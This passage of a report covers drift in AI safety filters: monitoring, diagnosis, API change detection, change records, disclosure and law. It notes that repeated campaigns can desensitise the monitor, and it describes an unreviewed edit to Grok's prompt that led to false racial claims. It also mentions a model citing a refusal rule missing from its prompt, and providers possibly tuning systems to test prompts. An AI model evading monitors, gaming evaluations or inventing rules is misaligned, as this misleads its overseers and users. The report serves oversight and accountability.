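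Sandoval and Topcu tested whether the monitor could detect a change in traffic that a frozen filter handled badly. They took recorded traffic for Llama Guard 3 and mixed in items from a harm category, such as fraud or disinformation, that the probes had not seen in training. These items' share of the traffic rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. They repeated this ten times for each of ten categories, and the monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs. The new category made up a median of 11.5% of traffic at the first alarm.

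By then the campaign was large. At that rate of increase, about 420 items from the new category arrive at the filter before the share reaches 11.5%. These tests provide no evidence that the monitor would detect a rise in harmful requests from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000.

The monitor also detected wrongly blocked traffic in all 20 runs of two campaigns that Sandoval and Topcu built to test this. On traffic with no campaign, it raised a false alarm in 14 of 90 runs. A simpler monitor, which compared the whole distribution of scores with an earlier distribution, detected all 100 campaigns at a median share of 13.4% and raised no false alarms in the 90 clean runs. An operator who only wants an alarm may therefore do as well with the simpler monitor.

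The probes are more useful after an alarm. Sandoval and Topcu then labelled fresh traffic with a language model and updated the probes, leaving the filter unchanged. The update used at most 1,200 labels, plus 300 to test the result, and kept recall and false blocks within 5 points of their earlier levels in 79 of 100 cases.

But after each repair, the monitor treated the new mix of traffic as normal. When Sandoval and Topcu ran several campaigns in a row, the last one raised no alarm in two of the five series. By then attack categories made up 54% of the reference traffic in one of those series and about 43% in the other. Without an alarm, nobody labelled the traffic, so Sandoval and Topcu couldn't confirm that those two campaigns were harmless.

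The error estimates are also accurate only while the probes are calibrated to current traffic, and drift can destroy that calibration. Staff can use the monitor to decide when to check the filter, but they still need labels to find out how many mistakes it is making. The method requires access to the filter's internal activations, and Sandoval and Topcu tested it only on simulated drift in single exchanges in English.

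### Finding the cause of an alarm

Staff should check the possible causes in a fixed order, beginning with those they can rule out in minutes:

| Possible cause | Check | If the check finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Version mismatch | Compare the fingerprint on every server with the approved one | Restore the approved version |
| Upstream change | Send stored texts through the embedding model or main model and compare its output with the saved output | Restore the old model, or recalibrate and retest the filter |
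| Traffic change | Rerun requests from before the alarm and see whether the decisions are the same | Have people read the new traffic |
| The filter itself | Run the anchor set on earlier saved versions | Return to the last version that passes |

A version mismatch may affect only some servers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse. The bugs went undetected for weeks, although they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. If a similar fault doubled a filter's miss rate from 5% to 10% on 16% of its traffic, the overall rate would rise only to 5.8%. Staff should therefore send the anchor set to each server separately.

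If old requests still get the same decisions, the traffic has changed, perhaps because of an attack, a new product or a news event. New reviewers, or a new version of a model that labels traffic, may also apply the policy differently, so staff should relabel some old cases before they conclude that the filter has drifted.

The last check matters most for a filter that learns in service. If the filter has gone through 64 updates since it last passed the anchor set, staff can find an update at which it began to fail in six runs, without testing all 64 saved versions. They test the middle version, discard the half that can't contain the fault, and repeat. The data behind the update they find may explain the failure.

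Staff should sometimes roll back a filter before they know the cause of the problem. They have strong reason to do so when the filter has started to miss severe harms or block many legitimate requests, and the previous version does better on the same cases today. Running both versions on the anchor set and a few hundred recent requests takes minutes, while finding the cause may take days. Staff should pause any learning, then save the suspect version and its logs before rolling back, or they may never find out what went wrong.

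Rolling back the filter is a mistake if the previous version makes the same errors, as it probably will when a new attack or an upstream change caused them. After an upstream change, staff have to restore the upstream model or temporarily send traffic to a different filter.

### What a customer can detect through an API

A company that uses another company's filter or model through an API sees only what it sends and what comes back, so it can't compare fingerprints or inspect the upstream model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of fairness audits, points out that audit evidence can go out of date without the auditor knowing, because the provider controls both the model and the information about it.

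*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, examines whether public documents let a customer connect a published safety evaluation to the system in use. It covers 13 providers, seven that develop models and six that host them. None met the paper's full standard. The documents did not consistently name the exact version tested, identify the served version in the API, or say which changes would trigger a new evaluation. Abraham and Bucknall, who scored providers on disclosure, also found none that let outsiders verify that the tested and served versions match.

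The workshop paper also reports four limited tests of deployed systems. The first examined answers that redirect a harmful request without refusing it. The second compared DeepSeek V3 at different endpoints (the addresses customers send requests to), and the third compared languages within a single deployment. The fourth repeated prompts over 30 days with settings meant to remove random variation. The tests showed that behaviour can differ by type of response, endpoint, language and date.

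The paper could not identify the cause of these differences, because nothing public tied the deployed system to a specific evaluated version. New weights, a revised system prompt, an updated filter or different routing could all change an answer, and the customer would see only the result. Abraham and Bucknall note that settings that remove random variation can make one version more consistent but don't guarantee that the provider is still serving it.

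The model's own explanation may not help either. *The Name Is Not the Model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a model that customers could reach by two routes. About a tenth of its refusals on one route, and none on the other, cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was absent from the logged prompt. A customer can't tell whether the model invented the rule or a hidden layer supplied it.

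A customer can still detect that something has changed, often cheaply. In the method that Chauvin and colleagues published in 2025, software sends the single letter "x" every hour and requests one token in reply. Some APIs also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the model's probabilities, for the most likely tokens. The software averages each token's log-probability over an earlier and a later group of calls and measures how far apart the averages are. It then shuffles the calls into two random groups many times. If hardly any shuffle gives a difference as large as the real one, the model or the system running it has probably changed. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

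Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 endpoints for a combined period of almost 43 years. That amounts to roughly 375,000 hourly comparisons, and a test at the 5% level would have produced about 19,000 false alarms. They therefore counted a change only when the difference was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This left 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. They asked some of the providers about the changes, but two declined to give details and two didn't reply, so most remain unconfirmed.

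B3IT, a method Chauvin and colleagues published in 2026, detects changes to a model using only the text of its answers. It doesn't require log-probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on the gateway OpenRouter returned. The method uses prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost equally probable. Even when the model is set to always pick the most likely token, tiny numerical differences make its answer to such a prompt vary. A small change to the model breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same answer every time.

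The software finds five such prompts, records 50 answers to each and later asks for three more at every check. If the two answers are equally likely, all three will match by chance on a quarter of checks for any one prompt. They will match for all five prompts on (1/4)⁵ of checks, or about one in 1,000. Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found lasting changes at eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model.

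Both methods were built for language models, but the same approach should work for filters. If a filter returns scores, a customer can send it the same texts every day and compare the scores. If it returns only "allow" or "block", texts close to the threshold should be the most sensitive to drift, like the tied prompts.

However, a highly sensitive test may respond to changes that don't matter and miss those that do. A switch to different hardware can set off an alarm, while a new rule against one phrase won't change the filter's output for the letter "x". To detect changes in policy, customers need test cases on the subjects they care about. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly tested OpenAI's moderation filter and several language models on more than 400 social issues. It found evidence that such monitoring can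 detect changes in company policy, including some that the companies had not announced.

A bank could check its provider's filter for drift on a small scale by storing 500 ordinary questions about loans and 500 requests that the bank's policy forbids, and sending them to the provider every week. If the decisions change, the bank can't determine the cause, but it can give the provider the dates and examples. Meanwhile, it can switch to a dated version, if the provider offers one, or put its own filter in front of the service and control that filter's version.

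## Records, disclosure and legal duties when a filter changes

When a customer reports that a filter's decisions have changed, the provider can explain the change only if it kept the right records at the time. Outsiders can see little of what providers record, and the laws that require more apply mainly to high-risk uses and to the developers of the largest models.

### What an outsider needs to reconstruct a decision

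Reconstructing a filter's decision requires two records. A decision log has an entry for each request, with the time, the filter's version, the score and the outcome. A change record has an entry for each version and shows how the filter reached that state. The version identifier links the two.

| Item in the change record | What it lets an outsider find out |
|---|---|
| Version identifier and fingerprint | Which filter made the decision |
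| Policy text in force | Whether the filter was meant to block the request |
| Threshold | Why the score led to a block |
| Approver | Whether someone with authority accepted the change |
| Reason | Which decisions were supposed to change |
| Test results and the version of the test set | Which errors the approver knew about |
| Start and end dates on each platform | Whether this version was running when the user sent the request |
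| Rollback history | Whether the operator later found the version faulty |

The dates have to be separate for each platform because updates often arrive at different times, as Anthropic's biology update to Fable 5 did.

Cisco's system comes close to this for its signatures. Swanda and colleagues tag every signature release with a unique identifier and keep several earlier releases available, which gives them a complete audit trail. They also keep a table that links each stored prompt to its labels, model scores, signature matches and origin. The policy text is most useful if only one rule covers each case. At Uber, Pal and colleagues find and resolve overlaps between the lists of allowed and forbidden requests, so that each of the agent's capabilities falls under a single rule.

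The decision log also has to distinguish a request the filter allowed from one it never checked. OpenAI warns developers that its moderation results can contain an error instead of scores. If a developer's software logs both cases as "not flagged", nobody can later tell whether the filter misjudged a request or failed to check it.

A filter that keeps learning after deployment needs a more detailed log. LiSA, for example, puts up to four learned rules into the classifier's prompt for each request, so the log has to list those rules and the version of the memory they came from.

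Storing every request would make decisions easy to rerun but would also create a large collection of private conversations. Cisco keeps customers' prompts only when it has permission. An operator without permission can store a keyed fingerprint of each request instead. If a user complains and supplies the text, staff can check that it matches the fingerprint and then rerun the decision. This works only if the user has the exact text, including any files or earlier messages that the filter read.

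### Answering a complaint from the record

This invented change record describes a stricter threshold that an operator introduced and later withdrew:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | F-31, replacing F-30 |
| Change | Threshold for dangerous biology lowered from 0.70 to 0.60; all other components the same |
| Policy | Version 8. Clause 4.2 forbids help with producing toxins; clause 4.3 allows advice on food safety |
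| Reason | Reviewers confirmed 14 missed requests about producing toxins, all with scores between 0.60 and 0.70 |
| Tests | On anchor set 5, misses in this category fell from 6.0% to 4.5%, and false blocks rose from 0.30% to 0.45% |
| Approver | Head of safety policy, 1 September 2026 |
| In service | 2 September, 09:00, to 9 September, 16:40, on all platforms |
| Rollback | Engineer on call restored F-30 after reviewers confirmed 31 false blocks on food preservation |

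On 20 September a user complains that the assistant refused to say how long to boil home-canned beans to prevent botulism. According to the decision log, the user sent the question on 8 September at 10:12, while F-31 was running, and the question scored 0.62 for dangerous biology.

Staff can now explain the block. The score was above F-31's threshold but below F-30's, so the new threshold caused it. Clause 4.3 allows food-safety advice, so the block was false and the user had broken no rule. Staff rerun the question on F-30, which is back in service, and it gets through. They can tell the user that the question was blocked by mistake, that they withdrew the setting responsible on 9 September, and that the question is no longer blocked. They don't have to reveal the threshold.

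Without the policy text, staff might have told the user that the question was forbidden. The record also lets an outsider question the approval. False blocks rose by only 0.15 points on the anchor set, but users soon ran into 31 of them on preserving food, so the anchor set probably contained too few questions about it. The rollback also reopened the gap that caused the 14 misses, so the outsider can ask what the operator did about those requests afterwards.

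### Grok's unapproved prompt

A change record can also expose an unapproved change, because the log will show a running version with no approver. xAI described one such change, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, to the system prompt of the Grok chatbot that answers posts on X. The edit directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic, and the bot began making claims about violence against white people in South Africa.

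In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI called the edit unauthorised and said it violated the company's internal policies. xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made the edit circumvented it. The company didn't disclose who made the edit, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025).

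xAI then announced three measures. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, add checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and set up a team to watch around the clock for problems that its automated systems missed. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. The review process had therefore failed to prevent a second incident within about three months.

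Staff can edit a safety filter's written policy as quickly as they can edit a system prompt. Publishing the policy text lets outsiders see how it changes over time, but it doesn't show that the servers are running that text. Someone who bypasses review could also leave the published copy unchanged. A stronger control is to have each server reject any policy text whose fingerprint isn't on an approved list, with different people controlling the list and the text. This still can't stop a bad change that reviewers approve.

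### Does a version number fix the detection model?

An operator who buys a filter can record only the version identifiers that the vendor provides. These may identify the operator's settings but not the model that applies them.

OpenAI offers developers the clearest choice, between dated snapshots of its moderation model and the name omni-moderation-latest. It describes the snapshots as a way to "lock in a specific version" so that the model's behaviour stays consistent. The name omni-moderation-latest gives no such guarantee, but it appears in the model field of the example response in OpenAI's guide. A developer who saved only such a response could not tell later which model had produced the scores.

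OpenAI has sometimes given very short notice of a change. In *Moderation Model Changed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer quotes a message saying that an earlier model, text-moderation-latest, would change automatically the next day. OpenAI suggested a "stable" model for anyone who wanted to avoid the update. The developer had never named a model in the code and didn't know whether the change would have any effect. By contrast, OpenAI announced the current family of models by name in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* and explained that their scores were calibrated to reflect the probability of harm, so developers could see why an old threshold might no longer suit the new model.

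Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a filter called Bedrock Guardrails. AWS's *Deploy your guardrail* describes a version as a snapshot of the guardrail that a customer creates when satisfied with its settings. The customer can then switch between versions. A snapshot of the settings doesn't necessarily freeze the detection models that use them, so customers should ask AWS in writing whether it does. A version's description is optional and limited to 200 characters in AWS's template, so customers need to record the approver, reason and test results for each change elsewhere.

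Customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud choose which categories of content to filter and how severe the content must be before the filter blocks it. Microsoft names some of its configurations, such as DefaultV2, a default it introduced in July 2024, according to *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service*. Microsoft's page on default safety policies lists the categories and thresholds but gives no version for the classifiers behind them.

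Two complaints on Microsoft's support forum show how this leaves customers unsure why a filter's behaviour has changed. Donoher (2025), in *Updates to content filtering?*, described a prompt containing an incident report that had triggered the self-harm filter about 60% of the time in July. In August it always got through, although he hadn't changed the prompt, the model or the filter settings. A volunteer moderator replied that Microsoft could adjust the classifiers without changing the API version and that it published no changelog for them. The reply wasn't an official statement. Because Azure also filters the model's answers, a change in how the model summarised the injuries could have had the same effect as a classifier update.

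In the second case, Lee (2026) reported in *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* that Korean questions that the filter had once blocked as highly violent now passed with a low rating. One asked only for recent technology news, so its new rating was probably better. The accepted answer pointed to the filter's settings and didn't establish that Microsoft had changed the classifier. Korean is also not among the eight languages that Microsoft says it specifically trained and tested these text filters on.

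| Filter | What a customer can name | What that name fixes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | A dated snapshot | The model, according to OpenAI |
| OpenAI moderation | The "latest" name | Nothing, since OpenAI can replace the model |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | A version of the guardrail | The customer's configuration; customers should ask about the detection models |
| Azure content filter | A configuration, such as DefaultV2 | Categories and thresholds, but not evidently the classifiers |

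### The Silent Updates Scorecard

In August 2026 Abraham and Bucknall published the Silent Updates Scorecard, which measures how well AI companies disclose changes to deployed systems. It covers whole systems, including safety filters, so an undisclosed change to a safety classifier counts as a silent update even if the main model stays the same. The scorecard requires disclosure to link the change to a specific named version and the date it took effect. By that standard, Anthropic's announcement of its new biology filter was incomplete if it didn't give the new classifier its own name, because "Fable 5" had also covered the old one.

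The Scorecard has 29 questions about version names, changelogs, differences between chatbots and APIs, retirement of old models, safety evaluations, reproducibility, and support for outside monitoring. One author scored nine providers using public documents and ordinary API access. The other checked whether the evidence, more than 270 entries, justified the scores but didn't score the providers independently, so another rater might have reached somewhat different totals.

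The companies scored an average of 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8, although Meta's API was partly closed to the public during the study. A low score means that outsiders couldn't verify some practices, which the company may still have followed.

The total score is a poor guide to how a company handles its filter. Questions answered with a number of days, such as the notice period before a model's retirement, are worth up to three points, while yes-or-no questions are worth at most one. A company can therefore gain more points from a long notice period than from disclosing changes to its safety filters. Only two of the nine providers marked safety-relevant changes in their release notes.

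Seven providers published numerical results from safety evaluations, but, as in the ICML 2026 audit, outsiders couldn't match any provider's results to the system it was serving. For example, OpenAI's 40-page report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but doesn't connect these names to "gpt-5-2025-08-07", which developers can request. Anthropic came closest, because it named a fixed version of Claude Opus 4.7 that developers could also use. However, some of its dangerous-capability results were the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

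None of the nine tied its content policy to a particular version either. Their usage policies apply to the whole service, so an outsider can't tell which policy governed the system at the time of a test. This is only indirect evidence about filters, because a usage policy covers what customers may do rather than what the filter should block. A company may keep careful internal versions of its filtering policy.

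Better identification is technically possible. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a fingerprint of its contents and keeps old versions available. An evaluator can record the fingerprint and use it to request the same version later.

Contracts can also discourage customers from checking for themselves. Six of the nine providers had terms that prohibited benchmarking or restricted competitive use so broadly that they might cover benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test systems in good faith for research, auditing or governance. Protection might depend on testers publishing their methods, having no commercial purpose and notifying the provider.

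### Three triggers for disclosure

Many rules require action after a "material" or "substantial" change without saying how large that is. Abraham and Bucknall propose three more specific triggers, each with its own duty:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A benchmark result moves past a set limit, refusals on a fixed set of safety tests change significantly, or the system gains a dangerous capability | Evaluate the system again in full |
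| Drift | Behaviour on a large, fixed set of prompts moves past a set limit while the system's name stays the same | Update the documentation |
| Component | The provider changes a part such as a classifier, system prompt, routing rule or tool | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The component trigger is the most useful for filters because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change in behaviour. It would have covered OpenAI's July edit to Guardian's prompt in Codex on the day it was made. Anthropic's biology update would also have set it off. That update would probably have set off the capability trigger too, because the filter blocked far fewer biology requests afterwards.

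An adapting filter could set off the component trigger so often that few customers would read every notice. SESG's six rounds of retraining would have produced six notices in about three months. LiSA can change its rules every day, and an operator who adds three emergency rules a week would publish about 150 notices a year. The operator could instead list each change in a file that customers' software can check, and write a plain-language notice only when the changes since the last notice add up to a set number of flips on the anchor set.

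The component trigger doesn't help when a supplier changes a model without telling the operator. The drift trigger can help, but only if the test prompts cover the affected behaviour. Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical limits only as illustrations. They expect some providers to tune their systems to the test prompts, so they suggest changing the prompts regularly or giving qualified outsiders a secret set.

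### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has the most detailed rules about systems that change while in use. Most of these rules cover only high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants or people's creditworthiness. A bank's assistant is generally high-risk if it evaluates whether a customer qualifies for a loan, but not if it only explains loan products. A filter built into a loan-evaluating assistant would normally be part of the high-risk system.

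Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after such a change. For systems that keep learning, it exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the original assessment.

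This exemption suits gated updates, because a provider could document what kinds of examples the filter will learn from, which tests each version must pass and how much its error rates may change. It suits online adaptation less well, because the provider would have to determine in advance how the filter and its performance will change without knowing what users will send it.

Other articles apply to the filter's records and its learning:

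- Article 12 requires systems to log events automatically, partly so that people can identify substantial modifications. Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, so a user who complains after a year may find that the entry has gone.
- Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. A filter that loosens because users mostly report false blocks is an example of such a feedback loop.
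- Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life.

The Act also requires technical documentation that describes relevant changes over the system's life. This documentation would include much of what belongs in a change record, but it is mainly for regulators. None of these articles gives ordinary users a right to be notified whenever a filter changes.

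These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and in August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

### Rules for the largest models and for medical devices

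Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties under the AI Act since August 2025. Article 55 requires those whose models pose "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply.

The Code lists filtering a model's inputs and outputs as a possible safety measure. Developers who sign it submit a report to the EU's AI Office explaining why a model's systemic risks are acceptable, and must update the report if something materially undermines that explanation. Weakening a filter against biological weapons could require an update if the explanation depends on that filter, but loosening a filter against rude language would not. The public may see only a summary of the report. A company that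 puts its own filter around another developer's model usually has no duties under this part of the Act.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers who have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new text and their reasons within 30 days. The framework must explain how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to require disclosure, so these developers largely decide for themselves when disclosure is required. A filter update that didn't change the model or the framework would probably not require a new transparency report or a revised framework.

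The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed procedure for planned changes, but only for medical devices. Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI software two years later. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan that describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, though changes outside the plan may still need one.

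| Rule | Does it reach a chatbot's filter? |
|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Only if the chatbot has a high-risk use, and not before December 2027 |
| AI Act, systemic-risk duties, and the Code of Practice | Yes, if the model's developer relies on the filter to control a systemic risk |
| SB 53 | Indirectly, if a large developer's framework relies on the filter against catastrophic risks |
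| FDA change control plans | Only if the filter is part of a medical device |

The bank's ordinary assistant falls outside all four. Consumer, contract and data-protection law still apply to the assistant, but if the bank wants notice of changes to its provider's filter, it should write that into the contract. The terms could include a dated version, 30 days' notice of planned changes, notice within a day of emergency ones, and access to the change record after an incident.

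### How much to disclose

Operators have a good reason to keep some details secret, since attackers read changelogs too. How much a detail helps them varies, however:

| Detail | Use to customers and users | Help to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Version and date | They can connect a changed decision with an update | Little, because repeated test requests reveal many changes anyway |
| Subject and direction of the change | They know what to test again | Some, because it suggests where to try |
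| Error rates by category | They can judge whether the filter suits them | Some, because it shows the weakest category |
| Thresholds, blocked patterns and test cases | Little for most people | A lot, because they can adjust a prompt until it just passes |

There is a strong case for publishing versions and dates. Attackers have a reason to probe the filter every day and most customers don't, so hiding the date mainly keeps customers uninformed. The other details need more care. If an operator announces that it has closed a gap while another platform still runs an old version, attackers can exploit the gap there. The operator can delay the announcement until every platform has the update, much as software companies often release a fix before they describe the flaw.

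Under a similar compromise in SB 53, developers may remove details from their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

A confidential audit could cover what the operator can't publish. An independent auditor would read the full change records, run secret test cases and use fingerprints to check whether the running versions are the ones the operator tested. The auditor would then publish the version names and whether they matched, without revealing a threshold or a blocked phrase. This could supply the link between the tested and served systems that the Scorecard found missing, but the public would have to trust the auditor. That is harder if the operator chooses and pays the auditor or can stop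 publication.

Auditors also can't examine every change to a filter that changes often. Suppose an operator released 50 versions in a year and 5 lacked proper approval. An auditor who checks 10 versions at random has about a 69% chance of finding at least one of the five, and one who checks 20 has about a 93% chance. If only one version lacked approval, an auditor who checked 10 would have just a 20% chance of finding it. Software should therefore check that every running version has a matching approval, so that the auditor only has to judge whether a sample of the approvals was justified.

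The operator could still rewrite its records before the auditor arrives. To make this detectable, it can publish a fingerprint of each change record on the day of the change. It should first add a long random code to the record so that nobody can guess the contents from the fingerprint. If anyone later alters the reason for the change, the test results or the approver's name, the record will no longer match the published fingerprint. A match doesn't prove that the original entry was true, so the auditor still has to rerun some of the tests.
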